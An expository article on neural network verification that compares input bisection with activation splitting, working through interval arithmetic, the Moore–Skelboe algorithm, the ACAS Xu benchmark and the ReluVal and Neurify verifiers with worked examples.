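# Input bisection in neural network verification, and when it beats splitting on activations

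## Verification, boxes and the two ways to split

Neural network verification aims to prove that a network behaves as required on every input in a given region. Testing can miss a fault even after a million inputs, because the fault may be at an input nobody tried. A program called a verifier looks for a proof instead, but its first attempt is often too crude to succeed. It can then split the problem in two and try again on each part. Input bisection cuts the region in half along one input dimension, while activation splitting makes one case with a chosen neuron inside the network switched on and another with it switched off.

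### The problem to prove

The region is nearly always a box, meaning all inputs that lie between a lower and an upper limit in each coordinate. With two inputs a box is a rectangle. Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*, a tutorial on one of the leading verifiers, state the task in a single line:

f(x) > 0 for every x in the box.

Here f is the network with the property built into it. Bunel, Lu and colleagues (2020) explain how to do this in *Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification*. If the requirement is that a weighted sum of the network's outputs exceeds some number b, an added last layer computes the sum and subtracts b, so the new output is positive exactly where the requirement holds. When there are several conditions, f is the maximum of their values if any one is enough, and the minimum if all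 must hold. For an image classifier that should keep its label under small changes to the pixels, the box contains every image whose pixels each differ from the original by at most ε, and f is the score of the right label minus the highest score among the others.

After this step, the property depends only on the minimum of f over the box. The property is true if the minimum is positive; otherwise, the input that attains it is a counterexample. A verifier can prove the property without finding the exact minimum, by proving a lower bound above zero.

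### Neurons, bounds and the triangle

Much of the work on splitting concerns networks of ReLU neurons (rectified linear units). Such a neuron computes a weighted sum of the values from the previous layer, adds a constant to get a number z, and outputs max(z, 0). The neuron is active when z is positive, so it outputs z, and inactive when z is negative, so it outputs 0. If the state of every neuron were fixed, the network would be a linear function, and minimizing it would be an easy linear program. But the states depend on the input, and the number of possible combinations grows exponentially with the number of neurons. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) proved in *Reluplex* that checking even simple properties of ReLU networks is NP-complete, so nobody expects a method that is fast on every network.

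A verifier therefore starts by proving a lower limit l and an upper limit u on each z, the value entering a hidden neuron. These limits are called intermediate bounds. The simplest way to get them is interval arithmetic, which adds the smallest possible values of the terms in the weighted sum to get l, adds the largest to get u, and carries the resulting range into the next layer. If l is at least 0, the neuron is active everywhere in the box, and if u is at most 0, it is inactive everywhere. In both cases the neuron is stable and behaves linearly. If l is negative and u is positive, the neuron is unstable, and only unstable neurons make verification difficult.

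For those, verifiers use a linear relaxation, which is a set of linear functions enclosing the true one from below and above. The standard choice for a ReLU comes from Ehlers (2017), in *Formal Verification of Piece-Wise Linear Feed-Forward Neural Networks*. Write d for the neuron's output. Then three inequalities hold for every z between l and u:

- d ≥ 0
- d ≥ z
- d ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l)

On a plot of d against z, they enclose a triangle with corners at (l, 0), (0, 0) and (u, u). The true function runs along the two lower sides, and the rest of the triangle is error. If l = −4 and u = 4, for example, the neuron outputs 0 at z = 0, but the triangle allows anything up to 2. The triangle's area is |l|·u/2, so halving both limits cuts the area to a quarter. This is the main reason smaller boxes give better bounds.

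Replacing each unstable neuron with a triangle turns the minimization of f into a linear program, whose answer is never higher than the true minimum. Solving thousands of linear programs is slow, so many current tools use a cruder approximation. In the version Li and colleagues describe, the verifier keeps the triangle's upper side but replaces the two lower sides with a single line αz, where α is any number from 0 to 1. It then works backward from the output, substituting the upper or lower line for each neuron according to the sign of that neuron's coefficient, until it has a linear function of the inputs that lies below f throughout the box. It can minimize this function without a search by setting each input to its lower limit if the coefficient is positive and to its upper limit if it is negative.

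Interval arithmetic, the linear program and the backward substitution are all bounding methods, which return limits that the output provably cannot exceed. They differ in how much computation they need and how tight their limits are, and any of them can be used in the loop described next.

### The branch-and-bound loop

If the lower bound is above zero, the property is proved. If it is below zero, either the property is false or the bound is loose, and branch and bound is the standard way to find out which. The method is much older than neural network verification and has long been used in numerical analysis. For a ReLU network, it works as follows.

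1. Take a subproblem from the list. At the start the list holds only the original problem.
2. Bound f from below on it. If the limit is above zero, accept the subproblem as proved and drop it.
3. Otherwise evaluate the network at some point of the subproblem. If f is zero or negative there, stop, because that point is a counterexample.
4. Otherwise split the subproblem in two, put both parts on the list, and go back to step 1.

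If the list is empty, the proved parts cover the whole box and the property holds. In practice, verifiers process many boxes at once. Li and colleagues process tens of thousands at a time on a graphics processor. They also search for counterexamples by gradient descent, both before splitting and on the smaller boxes, where a violation may be easier to find. If time runs out before the verifier proves the property or finds a counterexample, it returns "unknown".

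*Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks* (Liu, Strong and colleagues, 2020) defines a verifier as *sound* if the property holds whenever the verifier reports that it does. A verifier is *complete* if it never returns "unknown" and never reports a violation that does not exist. One pass of a bounding method is sound but incomplete. Splitting restores completeness, at least for a verifier with unlimited time.

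Activation splitting is finite. As *Learning to Split* (2025) notes, N neurons have at most 2^N patterns of active and inactive, and once a pattern is complete the network is linear, so a linear program settles the case exactly. Bisection has no such final step, because a box can always be halved again. It still finishes whenever the minimum of f is strictly positive, provided that the error of the bounding method shrinks to zero as the boxes shrink. If the minimum is exactly zero, the bounds may approach zero without ever settling the case.

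Proofs under these definitions are about exact real numbers, but computers round. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes a stricter check on counterexamples for that year's edition of the field's annual competition. The organizers run the submitted input through one fixed software version, and the input must satisfy the original limits with no tolerance. A counterexample whose output violates the property only within a tolerance of 0.0001 still earns points, but it no longer counts as evidence against a tool that reported a proof. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues concede that results very near the boundary can still change with the numerical details.

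### Both splits on one small network

A toy network from Bunel and colleagues is small enough to split by hand. It has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each between −2 and 2, and two ReLU neurons. The first neuron receives x₁ + x₂ and the second receives −x₁ − x₂. The output y is minus the sum of the two neurons' outputs, and the property is y > −5. Folding the property in gives

f(x) = 5 − max(x₁ + x₂, 0) − max(−x₁ − x₂, 0),

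which is just 5 − |x₁ + x₂|. The true minimum is 1, at the corners (2, 2) and (−2, −2), so the property holds.

Suppose we compute the bounds with interval arithmetic. Both neurons receive values between −4 and 4, so both are unstable and each can output as much as 4. The lower bound on f is then 5 − 4 − 4 = −3, and the proof fails. This happens because interval arithmetic treats the neurons separately, even though they can never both be large at the same input.

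Input bisection splits the box into two smaller boxes. Cutting along x₁ gives a left half, with x₁ from −2 to 0, and a right half, with x₁ from 0 to 2. The network is unchanged and each subproblem is still a box, so the same bounding method works with new input limits. Here, each half needs a second cut along x₂. The table shows the left half; the right half is its mirror image.

| Subproblem | First neuron at most | Second neuron at most | f at least |
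|---|---|---|---|
| Whole box | 4 | 4 | −3 |
| Left half: x₁ ≤ 0 | 2 | 4 | −1 |
| Lower left quarter: x₁ ≤ 0, x₂ ≤ 0 | 0 | 4 | 1 |
| Upper left quarter: x₁ ≤ 0, x₂ ≥ 0 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| First neuron inactive: x₁ + x₂ ≤ 0 | 0 | 4 | 1 |
| First neuron active: x₁ + x₂ ≥ 0 | 4 | 0 | 1 |

Splitting the box into four quarters completes the proof. In the lower left quarter, both neurons have become stable. In the upper left quarter, both are still unstable, but the proof succeeds because their limits have fallen from 4 to 2. Bisection therefore only has to make the ranges narrow enough, even if every neuron stays unstable.

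Activation splitting on the first neuron gives the last two rows. The inactive case adds the constraint x₁ + x₂ ≤ 0 and sets the neuron's output to 0. The active case adds x₁ + x₂ ≥ 0 and sets its output equal to its input. Although the constraint applies to the value entering a neuron, it also cuts the input region, here along the diagonal from (−2, 2) to (2, −2). The two pieces are triangles, which separate limits on x₁ and x₂ cannot describe. For a neuron in a deeper layer, the dividing surface is usually bent, because the value entering that neuron depends on which earlier neurons are active.

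Two subproblems are enough this time, but only if the bounding method uses the split constraint. In the active case, the first neuron can still reach 4, but the constraint x₁ + x₂ ≥ 0 forces the second to 0. Plain interval arithmetic over the box would miss this, again allow 4 for each neuron, and return −3, as if there had been no split. Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026), in *Closing the Loop*, point out the same weakness in fast linear bounds, which by themselves cannot use one neuron's split constraint to tighten the bounds on another. β-CROWN fixes this by attaching an adjustable multiplier to each split constraint and tuning the multipliers to raise the lower bound. Bisection avoids the problem because every bounding method already uses the input limits.

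Bunel and colleagues list two more practical differences. First, after splitting the input, the verifier can easily recompute tighter intermediate bounds at every layer, whereas splitting on a neuron may do little to tighten the bounds in earlier layers. Second, both halves of a split box always contain inputs, but in larger networks some combinations of neuron states are impossible for any input. In the toy network, requiring both neurons to be active leaves only the line x₁ + x₂ = 0.

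Activation splitting needs two subproblems here against four for input splitting, but this doesn't show that it is better in general, because the network suits it: a single diagonal makes every separation the proof needs. The triangle relaxation, a tighter bounding method, would have needed neither split, because it limits the sum of the two neurons' outputs to at most 4 over the whole box, which gives f ≥ 1. (Bunel and colleagues print the refined lower limit on y as −3, but it should be −4, the value at the corner (2, 2).) Which split does better on real networks has to be tested, and α,β-CROWN offers both. In 2025 its developers added a procedure that tightens intermediate bounds under either kind of split, according to *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025).

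### ACAS Xu, the standard test case

Researchers have compared the two splits most often on a set of networks for ACAS Xu, a collision avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. The system's designers used dynamic programming to compute a table of scores, one for each maneuver in each of millions of situations. Even after thinning by a factor of 180, the table took more than 2 gigabytes, too much for certified aircraft computers. Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen (2018), in *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, trained a neural network to approximate the table and reduced the storage by a factor of 1,000. The network can be wrong between the table's points, and Katz and colleagues argue that even 1.5 million simulated encounters, the scale of earlier certification tests, cannot prove that there are no such errors.

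Seven quantities describe an encounter. Two of them, the previous advisory and the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation, take only five and nine values in the version that became the test case, and each combination has its own network. That makes 45 networks. Each has five inputs:

- the distance to the intruder, in feet
- the angle to the intruder, relative to the aircraft's own heading
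- the intruder's heading, also relative to the aircraft's own
- the aircraft's own speed, in feet per second
- the intruder's speed, in feet per second

Six layers of 50 ReLUs each follow, 300 in total, and then five outputs. The outputs are scores for five advisories: "clear of conflict" (no turn needed), weak left, weak right, strong left and strong right. A weak turn is 1.5 degrees per second and a strong turn is 3.0. The advisory with the lowest score is selected.

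Katz and colleagues defined ten properties for these networks. Property 3 requires that the network not advise "clear of conflict" when an intruder is straight ahead and closing. The intruder is 1,500 to 1,800 feet away, within 0.06 radians of dead ahead, and has a relative heading of at least 3.10 radians (3.14 would be exactly head-on). The aircraft's own speed is at least 980 feet per second and the intruder's is at least 960. Both speeds stop at 1,200, the top of the networks' input range, so these limits form a box. "Clear of conflict" must not have the lowest score in this box, so the property holds if f > 0, where the single output f is the score for "clear of conflict" minus the lowest of the four turn scores.

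The properties' boxes differ greatly in size. The box for property 3 occupies about one forty-millionth of the full input range by volume. Property 7 requires that one of the networks never advise a strong turn when vertical separation is large, and its box covers the entire range of all five inputs. Property 6 needs two boxes because it excludes intruders near the line of flight, which leaves a separate range of angles on each side.

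The usual benchmark checks properties 1 to 4 on all 45 networks and the other six on one network each, which makes 186 instances. It is old, and its networks are small by current standards, at about 13,000 parameters each, but Ladner and colleagues still list it in the competition's regular track for 2026, with a limit of 116 seconds per instance. It is convenient for comparing the two splits because a verifier has only five inputs to choose from when it cuts a box, and up to 300 neurons when it splits on activations.

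## Interval branch and bound in global optimization

Input bisection comes from global optimization, the problem of finding the lowest value of a function that may have many local minima. Madsen and Skelboe's *The Early Days of Interval Global Optimization* traces the method to a 1962 Stanford technical report by Ramon Moore, whose 1966 book *Interval Analysis* made it widely known. Stig Skelboe turned it into an efficient algorithm in 1974 and used it five years later to compute the worst-case frequency response of two electrical filters, one with three uncertain quantities and the other with four. This was already close to a verification problem, since the task was to find the worst value of a function with few inputs over a box.

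### Interval arithmetic and the dependency problem

Interval arithmetic replaces numbers with ranges. For two intervals [a, b] and [c, d], the main rules are:

- [a, b] + [c, d] = [a + c, b + d]
- [a, b] − [c, d] = [a − d, b − c]
- [a, b] · [c, d] runs from the smallest to the largest of ac, ad, bc and bd

A ReLU turns the interval [a, b] into [max(a, 0), max(b, 0)]. *The “Second Derivative” of a Non-Differentiable Function* (Kubica, 2011) notes that a program can round every lower limit down and every upper limit up, so the result still contains the true value despite rounding errors.

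An interval extension of a function f is a function F that takes intervals as inputs, returns an interval, and agrees with f on single points, so that F([x, x]) = f(x). Replacing each operation in the formula for f with its interval version gives the natural interval extension. It is also inclusion isotonic, which means that if a box Y lies inside a box X, then F(Y) lies inside F(X). These two properties make interval bounds sound, because every point x in X is a zero-width box inside X, so F(X) contains f(x). Isotonicity also guarantees that splitting a box never makes the bounds worse.

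However, F(X) can be much wider than the true range. *Formal Security Analysis of Neural Networks using Symbolic Intervals* (Wang, Pei and colleagues, 2018), which introduced the verifier ReluVal, gives the example f(x) = 2x − x for x between 0 and 1. The function equals x, so its range is [0, 1], but interval arithmetic computes [0, 2] − [0, 1] = [−1, 2]. The lower limit of −1 would require the first x to be 0 and the second to be 1. This overestimation, called the dependency problem, occurs because interval arithmetic treats each occurrence of a variable as a separate variable.

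The error depends on how we write the formula. Scholz (2011), in *Theoretical rate of convergence for interval inclusion functions*, compares two formulas for the same function, 4(x² − x) and (2x − 1)² − 1. Over [0, 2], the first gives [−8, 16] and the second gives the exact range, [−1, 8]. The natural extension of a continuous function is always exact when every variable occurs at most once, as x does in the second formula.

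Nobody can rewrite a typical network in that way, because each input feeds many neurons and their outputs mix again in every later layer. *Effective inclusion methods for verification of ReLU neural networks* (Szász and Bánhelyi, 2024) measured the resulting overestimation on six networks, with input intervals 0.02 wide. On the smallest, with 3 layers of 50 neurons, naive intervals gave outputs 4.70 wide on average, against 0.62 for a method that tracks how each neuron depends on the inputs. On a network with 4 layers of 1,024 neurons, the average widths were 1,088.51 and 1.20. The true ranges are no wider than the smaller figures, so naive intervals were at least about 900 times too wide on the larger network.

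### Moore's subdivision theorem

Cutting the input reduces the error. For 2x − x, the left half [0, ½] gives [−½, 1] and the right half [½, 1] gives [0, 1½]. Together they cover [−½, 1½], so the excess width falls from 2 to 1. With N equal pieces, the union of the bounds is [−1/N, 1 + 1/N], and the excess is 2/N.

Moore proved that this happens in general. In the form that Madsen and Skelboe quote, his result applies to a box with n inputs whose widest side has width w. If we cut every side into N equal parts and evaluate F on each small box, the union of the results contains the true range and is at most Kw/N wider, where the constant K does not depend on N.

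Moore worked with rational functions and their natural extensions, but the argument needs only two hypotheses. F must be inclusion isotonic, and for some number L, F(X) must be at most L times as wide as the widest side of X, for every box X. The small boxes are w/N wide, so F on each of them is at most Lw/N wide. Each of these intervals contains at least one true value of f, so neither end can lie more than Lw/N outside the true range. The union therefore overshoots by at most Lw/N at each end, and K = 2L suffices. *(Extended) Interval Analysis* (Brucker and Stell, 2025) gives a proof of convergence under the same two hypotheses, machine-checked in the proof assistant Isabelle.

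ReLU networks satisfy both conditions. A weighted sum widens its input intervals by at most a factor equal to the sum of the absolute weights, and a ReLU never widens an interval. So even with naive interval arithmetic, the error shrinks as the input boxes shrink, which bisection needs to finish. But L is a property of the interval calculation, and multiplying these factors over many layers can make it far larger than the network's own Lipschitz constant.

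The theorem's uniform grid also takes a lot of computation, because it needs Nⁿ evaluations. With five inputs, 10 parts per side make 100,000 boxes, and halving the excess takes 3.2 million boxes. Madsen and Skelboe call the direct computation "mainly of theoretical interest".

### The Moore–Skelboe algorithm

Skelboe's improvement was to refine only the boxes that affect the answer. To find a minimum, the algorithm proceeds as follows.

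1. Put the original box on a list, together with the interval F gives for it.
2. Take from the list the box whose lower limit is lowest.
3. If F on this box is narrow enough, stop.
4. Otherwise bisect the box along its widest side, compute F on both halves, put them on the list in order of their lower limits, and go back to step 2.

The lower bound for the first box on the list is always a valid lower bound on the global minimum, because the minimum lies in some box on the list and no box has a smaller lower bound. The method needs only a formula for f, not derivatives. Van Emden and Moa point out in *Termination criteria in the Moore-Skelboe Algorithm for Global Optimization by Interval Arithmetic* that the method always terminates on a computer if it stops at boxes too small to split, because there are only finitely many floating-point numbers. In that case it returns the best lower bound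 that the formula and the arithmetic allow.

In 1979 Ichida and Fujii added a discarding step. Their version evaluates f at the midpoint of each box, keeps the lowest value found so far, and drops any box whose lower bound on f exceeds that value. This mainly saves memory, because the algorithm always processes the box with the lowest bound first, and a box whose lower bound is above the true minimum would never reach the front of the list.

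The textbook version of Eldon Hansen's algorithm processes the largest box first and, each time the best value improves, searches the whole list for boxes it can discard. Kearfott (1996), in *A Review of Techniques in the Verified Solution of Constrained Global Optimization*, notes that Hansen's own programs instead took the box with the lowest lower bound first, which Hansen and Walster found much better.

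*Hybridization of interval methods and evolutionary algorithms for solving difficult optimization problems* (2020) works through an example with the function f(x) = x² cos x + x on [−5, 3]. The table follows that example with the discarding step and adds a fourth round. In each round, the algorithm cuts whichever remaining box has the lowest limit.

| Round | New box | f at least | f at midpoint | Result |
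|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | [−5, −1] | −30 | −11.91 | keep |
| 1 | [−1, 3] | −9.91 | 1.54 | discard |
| 2 | [−5, −3] | −30 | −14.46 | keep |
| 2 | [−3, −1] | −11.91 | −3.66 | discard |
| 3 | [−5, −4] | −21.34 | −8.77 | keep |
| 3 | [−4, −3] | −20 | −14.97 | keep |
| 4 | [−5, −4.5] | −10.27 | −3.90 | discard |
| 4 | [−4.5, −4] | −17.74 | −12.31 | keep |

After four rounds, the minimum must lie between −20 and −14.97. Its actual value is about −15.31, near x = −3.70. The second round left the lower limit at −30 because, on [−5, −3], interval arithmetic still combines x² = 25, which occurs at x = −5, with cos x = −1, which occurs at x = −π. The third cut puts those two points in separate intervals.

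Verification is easier than minimization because the threshold is given from the start. Suppose the property is f > −22 on the same interval. After the third round, all four boxes have lower limits above −22, so the proof is complete, even though the minimum is still uncertain by several units.

The order in which the verifier processes boxes also matters less. If the property holds, the verifier must split every box whose bound is too loose to prove it, so any order produces the same set of boxes. A good order helps when the property is false, because the verifier may find a counterexample sooner.

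### Convergence order

Interval extensions differ in how fast their error shrinks. In Scholz's definition, a bounding method has convergence order p if there is a constant C such that, for every box Y,

f(P) − (lower bound on Y) ≤ C · δᵖ.

Here δ is the length of the box's diagonal, and P is a point in Y that the method specifies. Since f(P) is never below the minimum of f on Y, the inequality also limits the distance between that minimum and the bound. Halving δ halves this limit at order 1 and quarters it at order 2.

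Scholz proves that the natural extension has order 1 for functions built from Lipschitz pieces in which each variable occurs once. The centred form has order 2 if f is continuously differentiable and its derivatives satisfy the same conditions. It encloses f on Y by

f(c) + G₁ · (Y₁ − c₁) + … + Gₙ · (Yₙ − cₙ),

where c is the centre of the box, Yₖ is the interval for input k, and Gₖ is an interval containing every value of the derivative in that input. A variant by Baumann, also of order 2, replaces the centre with the point that gives the highest lower bound.

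The function f(x) = x² − 2x has a true minimum of −1 on the interval from 1 to 1 + w. The natural extension gives a lower bound of −1 − 2w, and the centred form, which is second-order, gives −1 − ¾w². At w = 1 the errors are 2 and 0.75, and at w = ¼ they are 0.5 and about 0.05. But at w = 4 they are 8 and 12, so the centred form is worse on wide boxes.

Scholz's experiments show both effects. On a one-variable test function, with a required precision of 10⁻¹⁰, the natural extension needed 270,502 iterations, the centred form 218 and Baumann's form 119. But on the three-variable Rosenbrock function, the natural extension needed only 179 and the centred form 133,015. Scholz found that the natural extension did better when the required precision was only 0.01 or 0.1. A verifier often needs only low precision too, because with enough slack it can stop while its boxes are still wide.

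For ReLU networks, the second-order guarantee fails for another reason. The proof requires the intervals Gₖ to shrink with the box, and they don't shrink at a ReLU's kink. On [−r, r], the derivative of max(x, 0) covers [0, 1] however small r is. The centred form then gives [−r, r], while the true range is [0, r]. The error is proportional to r, so the order is only 1. But on boxes where every neuron is stable, the network is linear and the centred form is exact.

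### The accelerating tests

Modern optimization programs rarely rely on bisection alone. Kearfott's review describes several tests that they apply to a box before cutting it.

Ichida and Fujii's discarding step is the midpoint test. Steps 2 and 3 of the verifier's loop perform the same test but use zero instead of the best value found.

The monotonicity test checks whether the derivative interval Gₖ contains zero. If it does not, f is strictly increasing or decreasing in input k throughout the box, so no minimum can lie in the interior. An optimizer can then drop the box unless the box touches the edge of the original region, in which case the optimizer keeps only the part on that edge. A verifier can fix input k at whichever of its two limits gives the lower f, which leaves one fewer dimension to cut.

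The monotonicity test also works for functions with kinks. Kearfott's *Interval Extensions of Non-Smooth Functions for Global Optimization and Nonlinear Systems Solvers* (1996) gives the rule for a maximum of two terms: the derivative with respect to the first term is 1 where that term is certainly larger, 0 where it is certainly smaller, and [0, 1] where either is possible. For a ReLU, these are the active, inactive and unstable cases. Multiplying the intervals by the weights, layer by layer, gives an enclosure of the network's derivative with respect to each input. Wang and colleagues use such an enclosure in ReluVal to avoid splitting inputs in which the output is monotone.

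The remaining tests need second derivatives. The concavity test (a check that f is not convex) discards an interior box if, for example, the second derivative in one input is negative throughout, since f cannot then have a minimum inside. This test never applies to a ReLU network, because the network is linear between its kinks, so its second derivative is zero there and does not exist at the kinks.

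The interval Newton step looks for points where the derivative is zero. With one variable, it computes

N = m − f′(m) / F″(X),

where m is the midpoint of the box X and F″(X) is an interval containing every value of the second derivative on X. Any point of X with zero derivative must lie in N as well, so the program can replace X with the overlap of the two, or discard X if there is none. For smooth functions this can shrink a box very quickly, and sometimes it also proves that the box contains exactly one such point.

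To measure how much these tests help, Kearfott fitted a straight line to four data points using three measures of error. The sum of squared errors is a smooth function of the line's two coefficients. The sum of absolute errors and the largest absolute error are piecewise linear in those coefficients, as a ReLU network is in its inputs. The table gives the number of boxes processed.

| Function to minimize | Neither test | Monotonicity test | Monotonicity test and interval Newton |
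|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of squared errors | 256 | 152 | 5 |
| Sum of absolute errors | 194 | 180 | 180 |
| Largest absolute error | 208 | 185 | 185 |

The Newton step made a very large difference on the smooth problem. On the other two, it added computing time without changing the number of boxes. On another non-smooth problem, it reduced the number of boxes from 8,403 to 6,399.

Kubica made the Newton step more effective by assigning a second derivative to the kink. For |x|, this is an infinitely high spike at zero, which an interval program can represent as [0, ∞]. On the box [−3, 5], the midpoint is 1 and the derivative there is 1, so N = 1 − 1/[0, ∞] = [−∞, 1], and the box shrinks to [−3, 1] without bisection. For the sum of |x| over 64 variables, the number of bisections fell from 1,536 to 149.

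That result is unlikely to transfer to networks. In Kubica's sum, each variable has its own kink, which always bends upward. In a network, one input typically passes through many unstable neurons, some of which bend the output up and others down. The interval for the second derivative is then [−∞, ∞], and dividing by it excludes no part of the search region.

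## Bisection with symbolic interval bounds: ReluVal and its successors

Naive interval bounds on a neural network start out so loose that bisection needs far too many boxes. ReluVal, a verifier that Wang and colleagues published in 2018, still bisects the input but bounds each neuron with two linear expressions in the network's inputs instead of two numbers. Later tools kept this approach and tightened the expressions.

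### Symbolic intervals

ReluVal stores a symbolic interval for every neuron. This is a pair of expressions, L(x) and U(x), that are linear in the inputs and bound the neuron's value from below and above at every x in the box. In the first hidden layer, the two expressions are equal before the ReLU because a neuron's value at that point is exactly a weighted sum of the inputs plus a constant.

A neuron in a later layer receives a weighted sum of outputs dₖ, each lying between some Lₖ and Uₖ. The sign of the weight w on dₖ decides which expression goes where:

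- If w is positive, w·Lₖ goes into the new lower expression and w·Uₖ into the new upper one.
- If w is negative, w·Uₖ goes into the new lower expression and w·Lₖ into the new upper one.

The swap is necessary because multiplying by a negative number reverses inequalities. ReluVal then collects the terms in each input, and terms of opposite sign cancel. Naive interval arithmetic cannot cancel these terms because by that stage its bounds are plain numbers, with no record of which input they came from.

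At a ReLU there are three cases.

1. If the largest value of U in the box is at most 0, the neuron is inactive and both expressions become 0.
2. If the smallest value of L is at least 0, the neuron is active and both expressions pass through unchanged.
3. Otherwise the neuron is unstable, and L becomes 0. If U is positive throughout the box, it stays; if not, ReluVal replaces it with its largest value, a plain number.

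Wang and colleagues call the replacement in case 3 concretization. It discards everything known about how the neuron depends on the inputs. Apart from rounding, it is the method's only source of error, so the bounds are exact on a box where every neuron is stable.

The ReluVal paper's example is a made-up steering network. Its inputs are the distance x to an intruder, between 4 and 6, and the intruder's angle of approach y, between 1 and 5. Two hidden neurons receive 2x + 3y and x + y, and the output is the first neuron's value minus the second's. The property requires the output to be at most 20.

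| Method | First neuron | Second neuron | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive intervals | [11, 27] | [5, 11] | [0, 22] |
| Symbolic intervals | 2x + 3y | x + y | x + 2y, so [6, 16] |
| Naive intervals, y from 1 to 3 | [11, 21] | [5, 9] | [2, 16] |
| Naive intervals, y from 3 to 5 | [17, 27] | [7, 11] | [6, 20] |

The naive upper limit of 22 is unreachable because it requires the first neuron to be 27, which happens only at x = 6 and y = 5, and the second to be 5, which happens only at x = 4 and y = 1. Symbolic intervals avoid combining these incompatible values and prove the property without a cut. Naive intervals can also prove it after one cut along y, since the two halves together give [2, 20], which is just tight enough. A cut along x gives [1, 21], which is too wide to prove the property.

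The method works well on this network because both neurons are active throughout the box. It does worse on the toy network f(x) = 5 − |x₁ + x₂|, where both neurons are unstable on the whole box. ReluVal's rules replace each upper expression with 4 and return a lower bound of −3, the same as naive intervals, so the proof needs the same four quarters as before. On the networks that Wang and colleagues tested, symbolic intervals still removed 85.67% of the naive method's overestimation.

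### The bisection search

ReluVal runs the usual branch-and-bound loop. It checks the midpoint of each unproved box for a counterexample and cuts the box along the input it estimates has the most influence on the output. The boxes form a binary tree, with the original box at the root and two children for every cut.

Midpoints are good places to look for counterexamples because the search bisects only the regions where the bounds have not ruled one out. In a test on 40 ACAS Xu properties that have counterexamples, ReluVal found one for every property. Carlini and Wagner's gradient attack found one for 24 of them when it started from 50 random points, and for 6 when it started from 10.

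ReluVal can also continue after finding a counterexample and separate the safe inputs from the unsafe ones. In one test, only the distance to the intruder varied, from 400 to 10,000 feet, and the network had to advise a strong right turn. ReluVal proved 163,915 small intervals safe, found a counterexample in each of 98,229 others, and left one undecided. The network was correct up to about 6,402 feet and wrong beyond that.

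Before bisecting, ReluVal applies the monotonicity test from global optimization. If the output is monotone in an input, ReluVal checks only the two endpoints of that input's range and never bisects it. In the steering example, the derivatives are 2 − 1 = 1 in x and 3 − 1 = 2 in y. Both are positive, so the output is largest at x = 6 and y = 5, where it is 16.

Rounding errors in any of these calculations can make a proof wrong. Suppose a neuron's range is [0.00000001, 0.00000002] and the computer keeps only seven decimal places. Both limits round to 0, so after a weight of 1,000 in the next layer the computed range is still [0, 0], while the correct range is [0.00001, 0.00002]. The true value lies outside the computed interval. ReluVal prevents this with outward rounding, which rounds lower limits down and upper limits up. For ACAS Xu, 32-bit numbers were precise enough.

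Bisection is easy to run in parallel, since no box depends on any other. But the tree is usually lopsided, so a few threads can still be working on deep branches when the rest have finished. While it runs, ReluVal identifies the branches likely to go deepest and moves parts of them to idle threads, rather than starting a new thread for every box, which would add too much scheduling overhead.

### ReluVal compared with Reluplex

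Wang and colleagues compared ReluVal with Reluplex, a solver by Katz and colleagues that handles ReLUs by reasoning about their active and inactive cases. They used the ten standard ACAS Xu properties and five of their own. The table gives seven of the fifteen results, with times summed over the networks tested.

| Property | Networks | Reluplex (seconds) | ReluVal (seconds) | Speedup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
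| 1 | 45 | over 443,560 | 14,603 | over 30× |
| 2 | 34 | 123,420 | 117,243 | about 1× |
| 3 | 42 | 35,040 | 19,019 | about 2× |
| 4 | 42 | 13,920 | 442 | about 32× |
| 6 | 1 | 220,331 | 47 | 4,729× |
| 7 | 1 | over 86,400 | 9,240 | over 9× |
| 12 | 1 | 2,556 | 0.1 | 24,580× |

The paper reports an average speedup of 200×, but its table does not yield that number under any usual average. Over all fifteen properties, the ratio of total times is about 8.5, the geometric mean of the speedups is about 120 and the arithmetic mean is about 2,300. All three are lower limits because Reluplex timed out on four properties. The range of speedups, from 1× to 24,580×, is more informative than any of these averages. ReluVal was never slower than Reluplex, but it was almost no faster on property 2, which took two thirds of ReluVal's total time.

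Part of the advantage may also come from hardware. ReluVal processed its boxes in parallel on a server with 16 cores, while Wang and colleagues describe solvers like Reluplex as hard to parallelize. For property 2, they also left out two networks on which rounding had caused Reluplex to report false counterexamples.

Properties 1, 2 and 12 use the same input box, in which the intruder is distant and much slower. ReluVal took about 325 seconds per network on property 1, about 3,450 seconds per network on property 2, and 0.1 seconds on the one network tested on property 12. The size of the box is therefore a poor predictor of how long a proof will take.

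Wang and colleagues also measured what each component adds to bisection with naive intervals. Symbolic intervals reduced the average depth of the tree by up to 49.28% and the running time by 99.99%. Halving the depth can save so much time because the number of boxes grows exponentially with depth. A full tree has 1,048,576 boxes at depth 20 but only 1,024 at depth 10. The monotonicity check reduced the average depth by 0.497% and the running time by 16.91%. Most of ReluVal's speed came from the tighter bounds, and its successors concentrated on those.

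### Neurify's linear relaxation

The weak point of symbolic intervals is the unstable neuron. Even if its range only just includes negative values, say from −0.1 to 4, ReluVal replaces the upper expression with the constant 4. Wang, Pei and colleagues (2018), in *Efficient Formal Safety Analysis of Neural Networks*, replaced this step in their next verifier, Neurify. If the value z entering a neuron lies between l and u, with l negative and u positive, Neurify encloses the ReLU between two parallel lines:

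u/(u − l) · z ≤ max(z, 0) ≤ u/(u − l) · (z − l).

Since z is a linear expression in the inputs, both lines are too, so they preserve the neuron's dependence on the inputs. Wang and colleagues call this symbolic linear relaxation. When z has different lower and upper expressions, L and U, Neurify applies the lower line to L and the upper line to U. It computes each line from that expression's own limits, which gives tighter bounds than using one range for both.

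Each line is at most −lu/(u − l) away from the ReLU. The upper line, which is the upper side of the triangle in Ehlers's relaxation, reaches this distance at z = 0, and the lower line reaches it at both ends of the range. No other line that bounds the ReLU from the same side has a smaller maximum error. For example, any line that is at or above the ReLU at both l and u must have a height of at least −lu/(u − l) at z = 0, where the ReLU is 0.

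Concretization has a maximum error of u. For the range from −0.1 to 4, that is 4, compared with about 0.1 (0.4/4.1) for the relaxation. A barely unstable neuron therefore adds almost as much error in ReluVal as a badly unstable one with the same u, but almost none in Neurify. Neurify's smaller error is useful for bisection, which often leaves boxes where a neuron's range only just crosses zero.

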